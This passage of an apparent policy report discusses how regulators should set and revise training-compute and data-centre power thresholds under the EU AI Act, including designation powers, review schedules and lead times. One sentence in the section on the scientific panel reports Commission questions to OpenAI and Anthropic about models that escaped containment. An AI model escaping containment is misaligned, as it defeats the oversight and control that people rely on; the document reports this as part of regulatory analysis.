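A cutoff tied to the largest training run adjusts automatically as that run grows. Erben and colleagues give the example of a cutoff at one-tenth of the largest known run, which would cover about 15 new models a year under the forecasts given earlier. They object that companies couldn't plan around it and that a leading developer could move it by choosing what to disclose. For example, if the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff would be 10^26. If one company then announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the cutoff would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a rival whose model used 2 × 10^26 would no longer have to report.

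The authority could partly answer both objections by basing the cutoff on the fifth-largest run in the confidential reports it receives, so that no single model moves the cutoff much, and publishing the resulting number once a year. A relative cutoff would still miss a small model that becomes dangerous through better methods.

Cutoffs set relative to other models' performance can cover too few or too many models, depending on the pace of progress. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines an advanced model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Few new models would meet that definition if progress stalled for a year, while a great many would in a year of rapid progress.

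The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. According to the European Commission, the criteria include test results, the number of users, how well the model scales and what tools it can use.

The power to designate individual models below the cutoff is the best available response to improving methods, because it can cover one surprising model without lowering the cutoff for everybody. It is also the hardest power for companies to predict, and a company facing designation has a strong incentive to contest it. Clear criteria would help make designations more predictable and reduce disputes. Officials would still have to know about a model before they could designate it, so the authority should test a sample of models from just below the cutoff.

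A matching power to exempt companies above the threshold is also useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly. The European Commission says that in the EU, a developer that successfully contests its model's classification is free of the extra duties as soon as it is told of the decision.

### Has the EU used its powers?

The wording of the EU's updating power could support either raising or lowering the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, still has a cutoff of 10^25. It states that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons. Better algorithms reduce the compute an ability requires, which could justify a lower cutoff, while better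 hardware makes larger runs affordable, which could justify a higher one. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the cutoff should follow the most advanced models, and so go up.

The European Commission describes its power to revise the threshold in different ways. In one description, it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary, and in another it "may". In the second, the Commission adds that it could also introduce further thresholds.

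Governments have been pressing the European Commission for well over a year to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

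Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the cutoff but postponed the criteria for designating models. In April, when the Commission had still not committed to a new cutoff, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the existing one within months.

Putting off the designation criteria was arguably the worse delay. In reply to Hooker's point that small models can outperform large ones, Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch the small ones. The Commission can still designate a model under the Act's general criteria, but developers have less idea when it would.

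The scientific panel that can raise an alert is also new, with members who took up their posts in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a November 23 meeting at which they planned their first work on testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. They had already contributed to questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. The account mentions neither a designation nor a new cutoff, and there is no sign of either elsewhere.

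Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would suit France and Germany and reduce the Commission's workload. It would also end the notices about models between 10^25 and 10^26, which cost companies little and are the easiest way to learn that such models exist. It would be better to keep 10^25 as the threshold for a short notice and move the expensive duties to a higher one. That might require amending the Act, since the power to update it covers the thresholds but not the duties.

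The 500 kW cutoff for data centers is harder to change. It appears in both the Energy Efficiency Directive and the Commission's reporting regulation, so the Parliament and the member states would have to pass new legislation to raise it. The Commission plans public labels for data centers and possibly minimum standards, but has no known plan to change the cutoff. There is also little statistical reason to change it, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy however efficient the chips are.

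### A review procedure

An authority could review a training compute cutoff every year and a megawatt cutoff every two or three years, since buildings change more slowly than models. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent staff to fixed reviews, because companies could time their releases around a known date. An authority could combine the two approaches by having permanent staff follow the data all year and propose new cutoffs on a fixed date, which would give companies some certainty.

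To revise the thresholds for developers, staff need the compute used to train every reported model, the five largest training runs, test results at several levels of inference compute, and the share of each large company's computing that goes to training, experiments and use. For data centers, they need the distribution of IT load, the types of AI chips and the number of chips on each network. They also need a small sample from below each cutoff, perhaps 20 models and 50 sites a year, because data from above a cutoff can show that it is too low but not that it is too high.

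**Signs that the number is wrong.** Some signs suggest that a cutoff is too low:

- The authority receives more reports than its staff can read.
- Tests repeatedly find little risk in models just above the line.
- The line has fallen below a hundredth of the largest run, in a law meant to cover only the most advanced models.

Others suggest that it is too high, or that it measures the wrong thing:

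- A model from below the line matches the dangerous abilities of models above it.
- A serious incident involves a company that didn't have to report.
- Companies bunch just below the line.
- Scores rise much more with computing at the time of use than with training compute.

The authority has reason to designate a single surprising model, but if several appear in a year, it should change the cutoff or the metric.

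Training runs that companies have already reported are a better basis for revising a threshold than forecasts, which involve much more guesswork. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges together ran from 25 to 2,007.

It still needs some, because the cutoff has to last until the next review. Suppose that officials want it to be around a tenth of the largest run, which is now 10^27, and expect fourfold growth over the year. They should set it at

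10^26 × √4 = 2 × 10^26

The cutoff then starts the year at a fifth of the largest run and ends it at a twentieth.

A lower cutoff for expensive duties should apply only to training that starts at least six months after officials announce the change. A developer may plan its chips three to 12 months before training, and a large run then takes two to six months, so a cutoff lowered without warning can affect a company that is halfway through a run it planned under the old rules. Two months is enough if developers only have to file a one-page notice. A higher cutoff can take effect immediately because it only removes duties.

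Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future cutoffs. Officials might announce a cutoff of 2 × 10^26 for 2027, an expected range of 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 for 2028, and the growth rates they used. A company planning a run of 6 × 10^26 would then know to prepare to report.
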